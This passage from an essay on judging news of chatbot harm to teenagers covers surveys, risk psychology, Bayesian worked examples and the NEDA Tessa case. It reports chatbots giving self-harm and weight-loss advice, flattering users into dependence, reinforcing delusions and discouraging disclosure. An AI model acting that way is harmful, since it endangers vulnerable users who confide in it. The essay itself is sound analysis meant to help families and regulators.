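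Search engines and forums are harder to compare with chatbots, since hardly anyone has tested chatbots' emotional support against them. A search for help with suicidal thoughts usually brings up a crisis line first, and a search engine doesn't argue or flatter. But a distressed person still has to pick through pages that may not fit their situation. Forums can offer contact with people who have been through the same thing, which no chatbot has. But a forum where members encourage each other to starve or cut themselves is probably more dangerous than any current mainstream chatbot. Someone who moves from such a forum to ChatGPT has very likely reduced their risk, even though a stress test of ChatGPT would still find failures.

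### How strong is the case for each use?

These ratings cover only the evidence of benefit, so neither a weak nor a strong rating shows how safe a use is.

| User and purpose | Evidence of benefit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adults writing at work | Well supported | Experiments measured time and had independent graders |
| Students with a well-designed AI tutor | Fairly well supported | Some trials found higher test scores, others only better practice |
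| Students who ask an ordinary chatbot for answers | Weak, with some evidence of harm | Homework improved but exam results fell |
| Adults with depression or anxiety who use a supervised, purpose-built chatbot | Well supported for a few weeks or months | Randomised trials, but with self-rated symptoms and mostly against waiting lists |
| Adults who talk to a general-purpose chatbot about low mood | Weakly supported | One small trial with mixed results, and no lasting benefit in a large one |
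| Lonely adults who use a companion chatbot | Weakly supported | Short-term relief, but no clear improvement after several weeks |
| Teenagers who seek emotional support from a general-purpose or companion chatbot | Unknown | The main trials enrolled adults |
| Anyone in a suicidal crisis | Unknown | Sincere personal accounts, but no trial large enough to show an effect on suicide |

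## How parents and adults weigh such reports

In late September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center began surveying 1,458 American teenagers and their parents about chatbots. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the parents' answers. 51% of the parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. About four in ten parents never talked to their teenager about chatbots, even though the Raine case had been in the news for weeks.

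### What parents know and what they allow

The 13-point gap doesn't mean that 13% of parents were confidently wrong. Only 18% said that their teenager didn't use chatbots, while 28% weren't sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots. But even if every parent who said yes was right, the other 13% of teenagers who used chatbots must have had parents among the remaining 49%:

0.13 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.27

So at least a quarter of the parents who didn't report any chatbot use had a teenager who used one. These parents might skip a story about a chatbot because they think it concerns other people's children.

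The table compares what parents would accept with what teenagers have done, using detailed results from the Pew Research Center. Figures are percentages of all parents or all teenagers.

| Use | Parents OK with it | Parents not OK with it | Parents not sure | Teenagers who have done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79 | 6 | 11 | 57 |
| Fun or entertainment | 69 | 11 | 16 | 47 |
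| Creating or editing images or videos | 66 | 14 | 15 | 38 |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 64 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| Help with schoolwork | 58 | 23 | 15 | 54 |
| Getting news | 50 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Casual conversation | 28 | 45 | 23 | 16 |
| Emotional support or advice | 18 | 58 | 20 | 12 |

Parents object most to the uses described in the lawsuits, which suggests that most of them judge chatbots by use rather than accepting or rejecting them outright. It is hard to allow some uses and prevent others, though, because the same app offers them all. According to the Raine complaint, Adam first used the chatbot for geometry and Spanish grammar. The parents' answers come from a single survey, so they can't show whether the coverage made parents more wary.

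Parents with lower incomes were more open to emotional support from a chatbot, and three in ten said they would be comfortable with it. Pew didn't ask why, but one possible reason is that these parents have fewer affordable alternatives.

Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. The 12% in McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), *How Teens Use and View AI*, is the lowest of several. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two thirds of them used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or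 when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

Use probably grew between the surveys, but the wording of the questions must explain much of the difference. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he had kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine after a chemistry test. He would surely count as stressed, but he might not say that he had sought emotional support. A teenager who does this every week could honestly answer no when a parent asks, "Do you use it for emotional support?"

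### What children and parents hope for and worry about

Children mostly describe AI as useful and fun. In the Common Sense Media survey, 89% of those who used AI did so for entertainment, 85% for schoolwork and 75% to create things such as images or stories. Of all the children surveyed, 26% expected AI to have mostly positive effects on their lives in the next few years, 14% expected mostly negative ones, and about half expected both equally.

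The same survey suggests that parents hear little about what goes wrong. Of the children who used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children, or about 6% of all the children who used chatbots, told a trusted adult the last time it happened. Many of these experiences were probably much milder than advice about self-harm. But if most children don't tell an adult, their parents will learn about chatbot failures mainly from the news.

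Many teenagers say their parents have no rules about AI. In *Generative AI in Uncertain Times*, Powers-O'Brien and Rochman (2025) surveyed 1,000 AI users aged 15 to 18 in July and August 2025. The survey was for the Family Online Safety Institute, whose members include large technology companies, and TikTok helped to fund it. Thirty percent said their parents had rules about AI, and 57% said their parents had none. In the Common Sense Media survey in March 2026, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Even among children who used AI every day, 34% said this.

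Parents often worry about things other than harmful advice. In a separate study of families' attitudes that Common Sense Media (2026) announced in March, 84% of parents worried about AI misusing children's data, and 70% about its effect on creativity. Seven in ten agreed that people will be unable to function without AI by the time today's teenagers are adults, and more than half feared for their children's job prospects. Over half of the children thought AI would benefit society, compared with under half of the parents. Three in four of each group wanted government oversight.

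The study also found that most parents considered using AI in school assignments unacceptable, whereas 58% of the parents in Pew's survey were fine with "help with schoolwork". These answers are compatible if parents distinguish between having AI explain a problem and having it write the essay, but a child may not know about this distinction unless someone has mentioned it.

### What adults think about chatbots for themselves and for others

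American adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. The gap was wider among teenagers, 26% of whom expected AI to be bad for society and 15% of whom expected it to be bad for them.

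In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% said they do more to hurt and 19% more to help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*). The figures for depression were similar (36% and 17%), and opinion was more evenly split on stress (29% and 22%). Around three in ten weren't sure, which is reasonable given how thin the evidence is.

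Adults under 30 were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people (49%). They are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, and about one in five do, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Those who see harm and those who seek support may mostly be different people, but someone could also believe that chatbots are bad for lonely people and make an exception for themselves.

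People often see themselves as exceptions when they judge risks. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Similarly, a person who reads about a chatbot that reinforced someone's delusions may believe the story and still not connect it with their own chatbot conversations.

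### Why a vivid case can seem common

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 of 99 participants wrongly picked the one with the famous names.

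News coverage can also distort judgments of danger. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. A year later, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found that two newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, although diseases killed roughly 100 times as many people.

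Availability, or how easily examples come to mind, almost certainly distorts estimates of how often chatbots cause harm. A reader may remember Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer but be unable to name anyone a chatbot calmed down, and repeated stories about one family can feel like stories about several. Availability can also make harm seem rarer than it is. Before 2023, hardly any parent could have recalled a death that involved a chatbot, but that was weak evidence of safety, just as ten headlines are weak evidence that harm is widespread. A parent can still learn from a chat log how a chatbot can fail, while ignoring the feeling that such failures must happen all the time.

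### Dread and harms that nobody can undo

People fear some risks far out of proportion to the number of deaths they cause. In research that Slovic summarised in *Science* in 1987, people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic scored high on what Slovic called "dread". People thought hazards with higher dread scores were riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose judgments followed expected deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

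The death of a child after secret conversations with a new technology has many of the qualities that cause dread, and some of them are good reasons for caution. Parents have little control over conversations they can't see, particularly if alerts are unreliable. Death is also irreversible, while a family that stops using a chatbot can start again later. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before accepting a small risk of death than before accepting a risk of bad homework.

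Dread distorts people's judgment when it makes them stop caring how likely the harm is. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, the typical answers were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. People adjusted for probability when they might lose money, but barely did so when the harm was frightening. Parents who react this way would treat a healthy 17-year-old who uses Claude for chemistry much like a suicidal 14-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

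Dread can also push people towards a worse alternative. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 350 additional road deaths in the following three months. A parent who bans a chatbot out of dread may not have considered where the child will go for answers instead.

### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

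In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen the person make larger ones. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) review research in which people often preferred human recommendations even after learning that an algorithm's were better.

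People react strongly to chatbots' errors too. In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's answer had been correct and then rated their willingness to use it again. The average was 3.58 after correct answers and 1.76 after wrong ones. Labels indicating an answer's reliability made no detectable difference to this. However, these participants saw the error for themselves and gave their ratings straight afterwards.

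*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examines a situation closer to that of a newspaper reader. In 13 experiments, 3,724 participants learned of a mistake made by either an AI system or a person working for a government, for example in allocating benefits. Participants were more likely to expect similar mistakes from other AI systems than from other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people tending to see AI systems as all alike, much as they see members of an unfamiliar group.

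Whether this reaction is a mistake depends on how far people generalise. If one helpline volunteer gives terrible advice, the next may be excellent, but every user of one version of a chatbot is talking to the same model. In the "Fake Friend" test, questions that got any harmful answers got them about nine times out of ten. One bad conversation is therefore better evidence about the whole product than one bad volunteer is about the whole helpline. Generalising to other companies' products is riskier, since tests have found large differences between them.

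Algorithm aversion was clearly an error in Dietvorst's experiments because the model was better than the person and participants lost money by abandoning it. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose chatbot is better than a friend or a therapist at supporting a suicidal teenager. A parent who rejects a chatbot for that purpose after reading about a failure is therefore not making the same error, though an adult who stops using one to draft letters because of the same story may be making it.

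A failure in one's own home deserves a stronger reaction than one in the news. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in either 1 in 10,000 conversations or 1 in a million, and a parent wants to know which. A billion conversations would produce 100,000 failures at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower. Newspapers could easily find a few examples at either rate, so a single story hardly helps the parent tell which rate is right. But the chance of at least one failure in a child's own 100 conversations is about 1% at the higher rate and 0.01% at the lower, so finding one there favours the higher rate by about 100 to 1.

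Research on how consumers respond when a company's algorithm causes harm suggests that people are "more forgiving" of algorithms than of humans, in the words of Gülen Sarial-Abi, one of the researchers (*When Algorithms Go Bad*, Journal of Marketing announcement, 2021). According to the paper itself, *When Algorithms Fail*, this is because people see an algorithm as less responsible for what it does. But the difference shrank when the algorithm seemed more human, for example because it had a name or interacted with the customer. Chatbots have names and interact with users, so they may get less forgiveness than other software.

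### Does the coverage change what people do?

Americans kept adopting chatbots in 2025 despite coverage of their harmful advice. Gottfried and colleagues report that 34% of adults had used ChatGPT in early 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, and that 44% used it in February 2026. For chatbots in general, the share rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49%. Between surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" the product to whether they "ever use" it, and began asking everyone instead of only those who had heard of it. Use probably did rise, but these changes make the size of the increase uncertain.

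The figures don't show whether the stories had an effect, because they don't show what would have happened without them. Chatbots improved a great deal that year, and companies built them into search engines, phones and office software. If ChatGPT use would have reached 47% without the coverage, then the coverage would have kept about 8 million American adults from using it, and Pew would still have recorded a large increase.

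A survey that asks only whether people use a chatbot would also miss changes in how they use it. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct link between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it. Trust was linked to intention indirectly, through how useful and easy to use the chatbot seemed. The researchers suggest that students with little trust may check its answers or use it only for unimportant tasks. Such a survey would record no change in a teenager who stopped confiding in ChatGPT after reading about Adam Raine but still used it for maths.

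In interviews with Chinese middle-school pupils for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), one pupil avoided telling a chatbot personal things because they worried it might come to influence their emotions. The researchers think claims about AI on social media may lead teenagers to use chatbots less often or avoid certain uses, but interviews can't measure how many do so.

Pew Research Center offered people who don't use chatbots five possible reasons for not using them, and fear of harmful advice wasn't one of them. Sixty percent gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave privacy and 45% gave inaccuracy, according to *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) and its detailed results. Some people put off by reports of harmful advice may have chosen "not interested" or "I don't trust them to give accurate information" instead.

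Warnings about suicide have changed teenagers' behaviour on a large scale before. In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, and the press covered this heavily. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Christine Lu and colleagues found that by the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31% below its earlier trend. An indirect measure of suicide attempts was about 22% above its trend, though critics doubted that the measure was reliable. The researchers found no change in suicide deaths.

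The comparison with chatbots is loose because a government agency issued those warnings, and doctors, who control access to the drugs, acted on them. A chatbot is free and already on the child's phone. But the study shows that frightening news can reduce use considerably, and that this doesn't necessarily reduce harm.

A better study of how parents respond to reports of chatbot failures would randomly assign parents to read a story about a failure, the same story with information about how common such cases are, or a story about something else. Researchers would then follow the families for several months and, with permission, record the children's phone use, including the purpose and length of each chatbot conversation. Without the follow-up, the study would measure only an initial reaction that might fade within a week.

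The clearest effects of these reports so far may be on companies. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers after several lawsuits. Even families who ignored the reports may be using products that companies changed because of them.

### When people dismiss a sound warning

Experience with a chatbot can make people underestimate rare dangers. In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had some participants read the odds of a gamble and others learn them by trying it repeatedly. Participants who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who learned from experience gave them too little, partly because many had tried the gamble only a few times and had never seen the rare outcome.

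People who know chatbots mainly from the news are likely to overestimate the risk of harmful advice, because they have read about the rare cases where it happened. Daily users are likely to underestimate it, because they have had hundreds of conversations without seeing such advice. A few hundred safe conversations can't rule out a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

A product's usefulness can make it feel safer. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found in 2000 that people who read about the large benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, judged its risks to be lower, even though they had learned nothing about the risks. A chatbot that has improved a child's chemistry grade may seem less dangerous for the same reason. Flattery probably strengthens this effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Cheng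 and colleagues, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more.

Many of the Chinese pupils blamed the chatbot's wrong answers on how they had phrased the question and tried again. That is often sensible in maths, but a distressed teenager who does the same after a cruel or dangerous reply is unlikely to report it to anyone. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children believed that AI can tell true statements from false ones, and only 35% knew that it can't.

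*Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that parents may apply what they learned from television and social media to AI, and that unfamiliarity with AI may limit how well they can deal with its particular risks. Content filters and time limits, for example, wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had begun to agree with a child's belief that nobody else cares about her.

Worry alone doesn't seem to make many teenagers stop using AI. Only 7% of the teenagers whom Powers-O'Brien and Rochman surveyed had no concerns about it, yet none of the 18 in their focus groups had given it up. The researchers recruited only current users, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped. Convenience and speed may explain why the others carried on, since 30% of those surveyed named convenience as AI's main benefit and another 18% named speed. One 17-year-old said she felt like a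 hypocrite for campaigning about the climate while asking AI for a recipe.

Enthusiasm explains less of it. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a separate survey of 1,211 young people, in which only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Most children who used AI also told Common Sense Media that going without it for a month wouldn't be hard, but 42% of daily users said it would be. Daily users, who are the most exposed to a chatbot's failures, may therefore also be the most reluctant to act on a warning about them.

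## Deciding whether, for whom and on what terms

A frightening story can change someone's mind about a chatbot too much, and months of trouble-free use can keep it from changing enough. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, helps to work out how far a report should move a belief:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a parent wants to know whether a chatbot is dangerous or ordinary. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a dangerous chatbot contributes to 50 press-reported tragedies a year per billion users, and an ordinary one contributes to 5. Before reading the report, the parent thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the chatbot is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the chatbot is ordinary.

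A chatbot with a billion users is practically certain to be in the news within a year, whether it is dangerous or ordinary. If an ordinary one contributes to five such tragedies in an average year, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99.3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.993, or about 1.007, so the mere existence of a report should raise the parent's estimate that the chatbot is dangerous only from 10% to about 10.1%.

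The same story about a small app would be much stronger evidence. With a million users, a dangerous chatbot would lead to a reported tragedy in about 4.9% of years and an ordinary one in about 0.5%. That gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 10, which should raise the parent's 10% to about 52%. Headlines rarely include the number of users, although it greatly affects how strong the evidence is.

What a report contains can also be much stronger evidence than its existence. Suppose it quotes a long stretch of a chat log in which the chatbot gives a teenager dangerous information, and that such a log is four times as likely to turn up if the chatbot is dangerous. The ratio isn't higher because the worst conversation among a billion users would look terrible for either kind of chatbot. Then independent researchers get the same failure in the consumer app with everyday wording, which is ten times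 as likely if the chatbot is dangerous:

1/9 × 4 × 10 ≈ 4.4

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 82%. If the company then releases a new version, and a careful retest gives a clean result that is eight times as likely for an ordinary chatbot, the probability falls to about 36%. The parent should still be more worried than before the story.

Multiplying the ratios like this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A second newspaper report that quotes the same complaint adds no evidence, so its ratio is 1.

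The probability at which someone should stop using a chatbot depends on what they would lose and what they use it for. A family whose child can get the same help from a teacher might reasonably stop at 10%. An accountant who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets might carry on at 82%, because she doesn't have the kinds of conversations that are dangerous.

### Are the cases too rare to matter?

Most people never have a dangerous conversation with a chatbot, so the accountant can probably treat the reported cases as too rare to matter. But the average risk is a poor guide for someone whose own risk is far from average. Peanuts are harmless to about 98% of American children, which is a good reason for most families to keep buying peanut butter but doesn't make it safe for a child who is allergic. Similarly, a teenager who talks to a chatbot about suicide most evenings could face hundreds of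 times the typical risk.

Doctors have no test for who will come to harm, as they do for a peanut allergy. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some people whom clinicians judge to be at low risk die soon afterwards. Many teenagers who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody, so "no known difficulties" is less reassuring than it sounds.

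Milder harm may be fairly common among people who are already in treatment. In a survey reported in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 36% of psychologists said they had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The share of patients affected could be much lower. If each psychologist had ten patients who used chatbots, and 1.6% of those patients developed distorted thinking or delusions, about 15% of psychologists would see at least one case. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with worrying cases may have been more likely to respond.

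### Should children stay off chatbots until companies prove them safe?

Because harm to a child can be grave and irreversible, some people would keep children off chatbots until someone shows that the chatbots are safe. This follows the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever promotes a risky activity. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, a study of 95 medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of deaths, quotes a well-known statement of the principle. Putting that burden on chatbot companies seems fair, since they earn the money and hold the conversation logs.

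Taken literally, though, "until they are safe" means never. Suppose researchers gave a chatbot to 300,000 teenagers for a year. At the usual American rate, about 27 of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and chance alone would move that number by about five in either direction. The researchers would need a comparison group of the same size, and they could still miss a few deaths caused by the chatbot. The company would also have replaced the model by the time they published.

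Keeping children off chatbots is also difficult. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling patients and families on using AI chatbots*, a June 2026 answer to a paediatrician's question, calls a message to avoid all chatbots "likely not realistic", partly because companies have built them into search engines, social media and games. A child who gets round a ban, for example by using a friend's phone, may also have fewer protections than one with a supervised account.

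The precautionary argument is much stronger if companies could supply the required proof, such as an independent audit of crisis conversations or alerts that reliably reach parents. It is also stronger when people lose little by waiting. A 13-year-old who has to wait until 18 to use a companion chatbot gives up no benefit that anyone has shown. Precaution therefore seems to me a good enough reason to keep children off companion chatbots, but not to forbid supervised help with algebra from a chatbot.

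### Can a few cases reveal a defect?

Drug regulators often act on a few cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best available evidence for 330 of the withdrawals, or 71%. The share was 35% among medicines launched between 2000 and 2008, though there were only 26 of those. Regulators who acted on case reports didn't necessarily act quickly, as the median time between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years.

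The review covered only withdrawn medicines, so it left out every medicine that attracted worrying reports but stayed on sale. The 71% is therefore not the share of alarming case reports that turn out to be right. Withdrawal also isn't proof of harm, since regulators may act before they are sure.

A case report about a drug is most convincing when the reaction is unusual, stops when the patient stops taking the drug, and returns when they take it again. A report linking a chatbot to a suicide doesn't fit this pattern, because suicide has many causes and nobody can repeat the events to test the link. Case reports are much better evidence that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, because the chat log records the reply and researchers can send similar messages to see whether it happens again.

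Manufacturers recall products on similar grounds. In September 2016 Samsung recalled about 2.5 million Galaxy Note 7 phones after 35 reported battery faults, about 1 in every 70,000 phones. The cases were rare, but engineers could examine the burnt batteries, and millions of customers had the same model. Samsung abandoned the model after some of the replacement phones also caught fire.

A few well-documented cases can therefore justify an investigation, a repair or a recall, even when nobody knows how common the harm is. But someone has to collect those cases. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where users, relatives and health professionals could report harm from chatbots, as they already can for medicines.

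### NEDA and its chatbot Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after a few people complained. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders and to give only prewritten replies. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) describes their randomised trial of it in women at high risk. The Hospitalist reports that women who used the chatbot became less concerned about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

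Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss tips. According to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023), the charity at first dismissed an advocate's claims about Tessa, then deleted its statement when evidence supported them. It took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots.

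Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature that let the chatbot write new replies. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the feature. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That hardly describes Maxwell, whose first question any visitor might have asked.

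NEDA didn't need to know how often this happened, because almost everyone Tessa was meant for was vulnerable to this kind of advice. The screenshots were also unusually strong evidence, since a chatbot restricted to the researchers' scripts should not have been able to give such replies. A single genuine screenshot was enough to show that Tessa had changed and that the trial had tested a different product from the one people were using.

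The charity could probably have found this out sooner. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots of Tessa dividing snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones, and Cass removed the wording. Cass said those lines were prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, said her team didn't write them. If both are right, somebody had already altered the scripts seven months before the scandal.

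NEDA was right to withdraw Tessa, but it was also closing its human helpline. KFF Health News reports that the helpline had been unable to respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and could take 6 to 11 days to answer messages, though a slow reply from a trained person is still better than none. NEDA continued to offer a screening tool and a map of resources. But it could have kept the helpline open until it had a working replacement, or asked Cass to restore the scripted version that the researchers had tested.

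### Why a parent and a regulator can rightly disagree

A risk too small to change one family's decision can still cost many lives across a country. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 120,000 of the 12 million American teenagers who use ChatGPT are especially vulnerable, and that its failures kill 1 in 20,000 of them a year. For the rest, the risk is 1 in a million:

- 120,000 ÷ 20,000 = 6 deaths among vulnerable teenagers
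- 11,880,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 12 deaths among the others

The parent of a typical teenager could reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in a million, which is about a ninetieth of an average American teenager's yearly risk of suicide. But a regulator can't ignore 18 deaths, and it couldn't prevent most of them by protecting only the vulnerable group, since two thirds are among everyone else. If a cheap change to the software prevented half of the deaths, the regulator should require it, even though hardly any family would notice the difference. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* discusses this "prevention paradox", in which a policy can be excellent for a population but only marginally useful to each person in it.

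The regulator has to multiply the benefits by 12 million too. If conversations with ChatGPT prevented one suicide a year for every 500,000 of these teenagers, they would save 24 lives a year, and a complete ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows how many suicides they actually prevent. The argument therefore supports requiring better safeguards more clearly than it supports a ban.

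The American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 of its members, and 78% supported age restrictions for AI chatbots, which go further than safeguards. A mother could agree, vote accordingly, and still let her 15-year-old use ChatGPT for chemistry without contradicting herself.

### What professional bodies advise

The advice is most consistent on companion chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a sheet for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, warns that AI companions are not safe for children and urges parents to consider restricting or removing access. The American Academy of Pediatrics passes on Common Sense Media's recommendation that nobody under 18 use them. A researcher quoted in Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *CHOP researchers emphasize benefits and risks* calls AI "a tool, not a companion".

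AACAP's sheet is less clear about what separates companions from ordinary chatbots. It lists help with schoolwork among the reasons teenagers use AI companions, so a parent could easily conclude that ChatGPT is one. It also advises parents to use AI tools with their children, which seems to conflict with the advice to remove them unless the two concern different products.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* calls on OpenAI to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT for now, while the American Academy of Pediatrics accepts that general-purpose chatbots could be useful for homework and finding information. They disagree partly because the institute is judging whether a product meets its safety standard, while the academy is advising families whose children will come across chatbots anyway. The institute's assessment is a good reason for OpenAI to improve ChatGPT,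 but a family can accept its findings and still allow a narrow use that mostly avoids the failures it describes.

Guidance also differs on emotional support. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* recommends against using AI for it at all, while the American Academy of Pediatrics lists a nonjudgmental space for sharing emotions as a possible benefit for young adolescents. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) warns against using a chatbot in place of a therapist but says one may be a suitable addition to therapy. Psychologists seem to distinguish between patients, as 54% of those in the association's survey were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about others.

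The association's newer guide is more practical. It suggests asking a chatbot to challenge your thinking and checking any medical information with a professional. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, the guide also accepts uses such as organising thoughts and preparing for appointments.

Agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they rely on each other. The paediatricians cite the psychologists and Common Sense Media, the psychologists recommend Common Sense Media's materials, and Syracuse draws on the psychologists and the Jed Foundation. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* endorses the psychologists' advisory. No trial has tested whether families who follow any of this advice do better. It is still sensible advice from people who see many distressed children, and most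 of it takes little effort to follow.

### A procedure for the decision

1. Name the purpose. "Chemistry revision" is specific enough to check later, but "using AI" isn't. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, points out that one person's use can shift over time, so look again after a month at what the chatbot is really for.
2. Consider how vulnerable the user is. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of later suicide. Depression, an eating disorder, isolation and a recent loss matter too, as does any history of psychosis or mania. The American Psychological Association adds that chatbots may feed the constant search for reassurance in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.
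3. Work out what the person would do without it. The answer might be a teacher, a friend or a therapist, but it might also be a worse website or nobody.
4. Identify the product, the version and the type of account, then compare them with those in the report. A story about a companion app from 2024 may have little to do with the chatbot on this phone.
5. Check the safeguards on the device itself. Look at the date of birth on the account, whether it is linked to a parent's, whether the quiet hours work and which other chatbots are installed. Treat alerts as a bonus, since they failed to arrive in many tests. Don't pretend to be in crisis on a child's account to see what happens, because the chatbot may remember it, and a few good replies prove little anyway.
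6. Agree in advance on the signs that should stop use. The American Psychological Association suggests watching for someone who hides their use, prefers the chatbot to people or spends excessive time with it. The American Academy of Pediatrics adds changes in sleep, withdrawal from friends and talk of an "AI friend". A reply that encourages self-harm or discourages the user from telling someone should stop use that day.
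7. Decide what news would reopen the question. A chat log or an independent test involving the same product and a similar user should, and so should a new owner or the loss of a safeguard. A good retest might justify loosening the rules. News at home counts as well, such as a bereavement, bullying or a new diagnosis.

A parent can't do much of this without the child's help. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests starting with easy questions, such as "Can you show me how it works?" Such questions are likely to reveal more than asking about emotional support.

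### A 15-year-old who wants help with homework

She has no known difficulties, sleeps well and sees her friends. Her parents have read about the Raine case and wonder whether to block ChatGPT. Her alternatives are an overworked maths teacher and a search engine, which now often includes a chatbot too.

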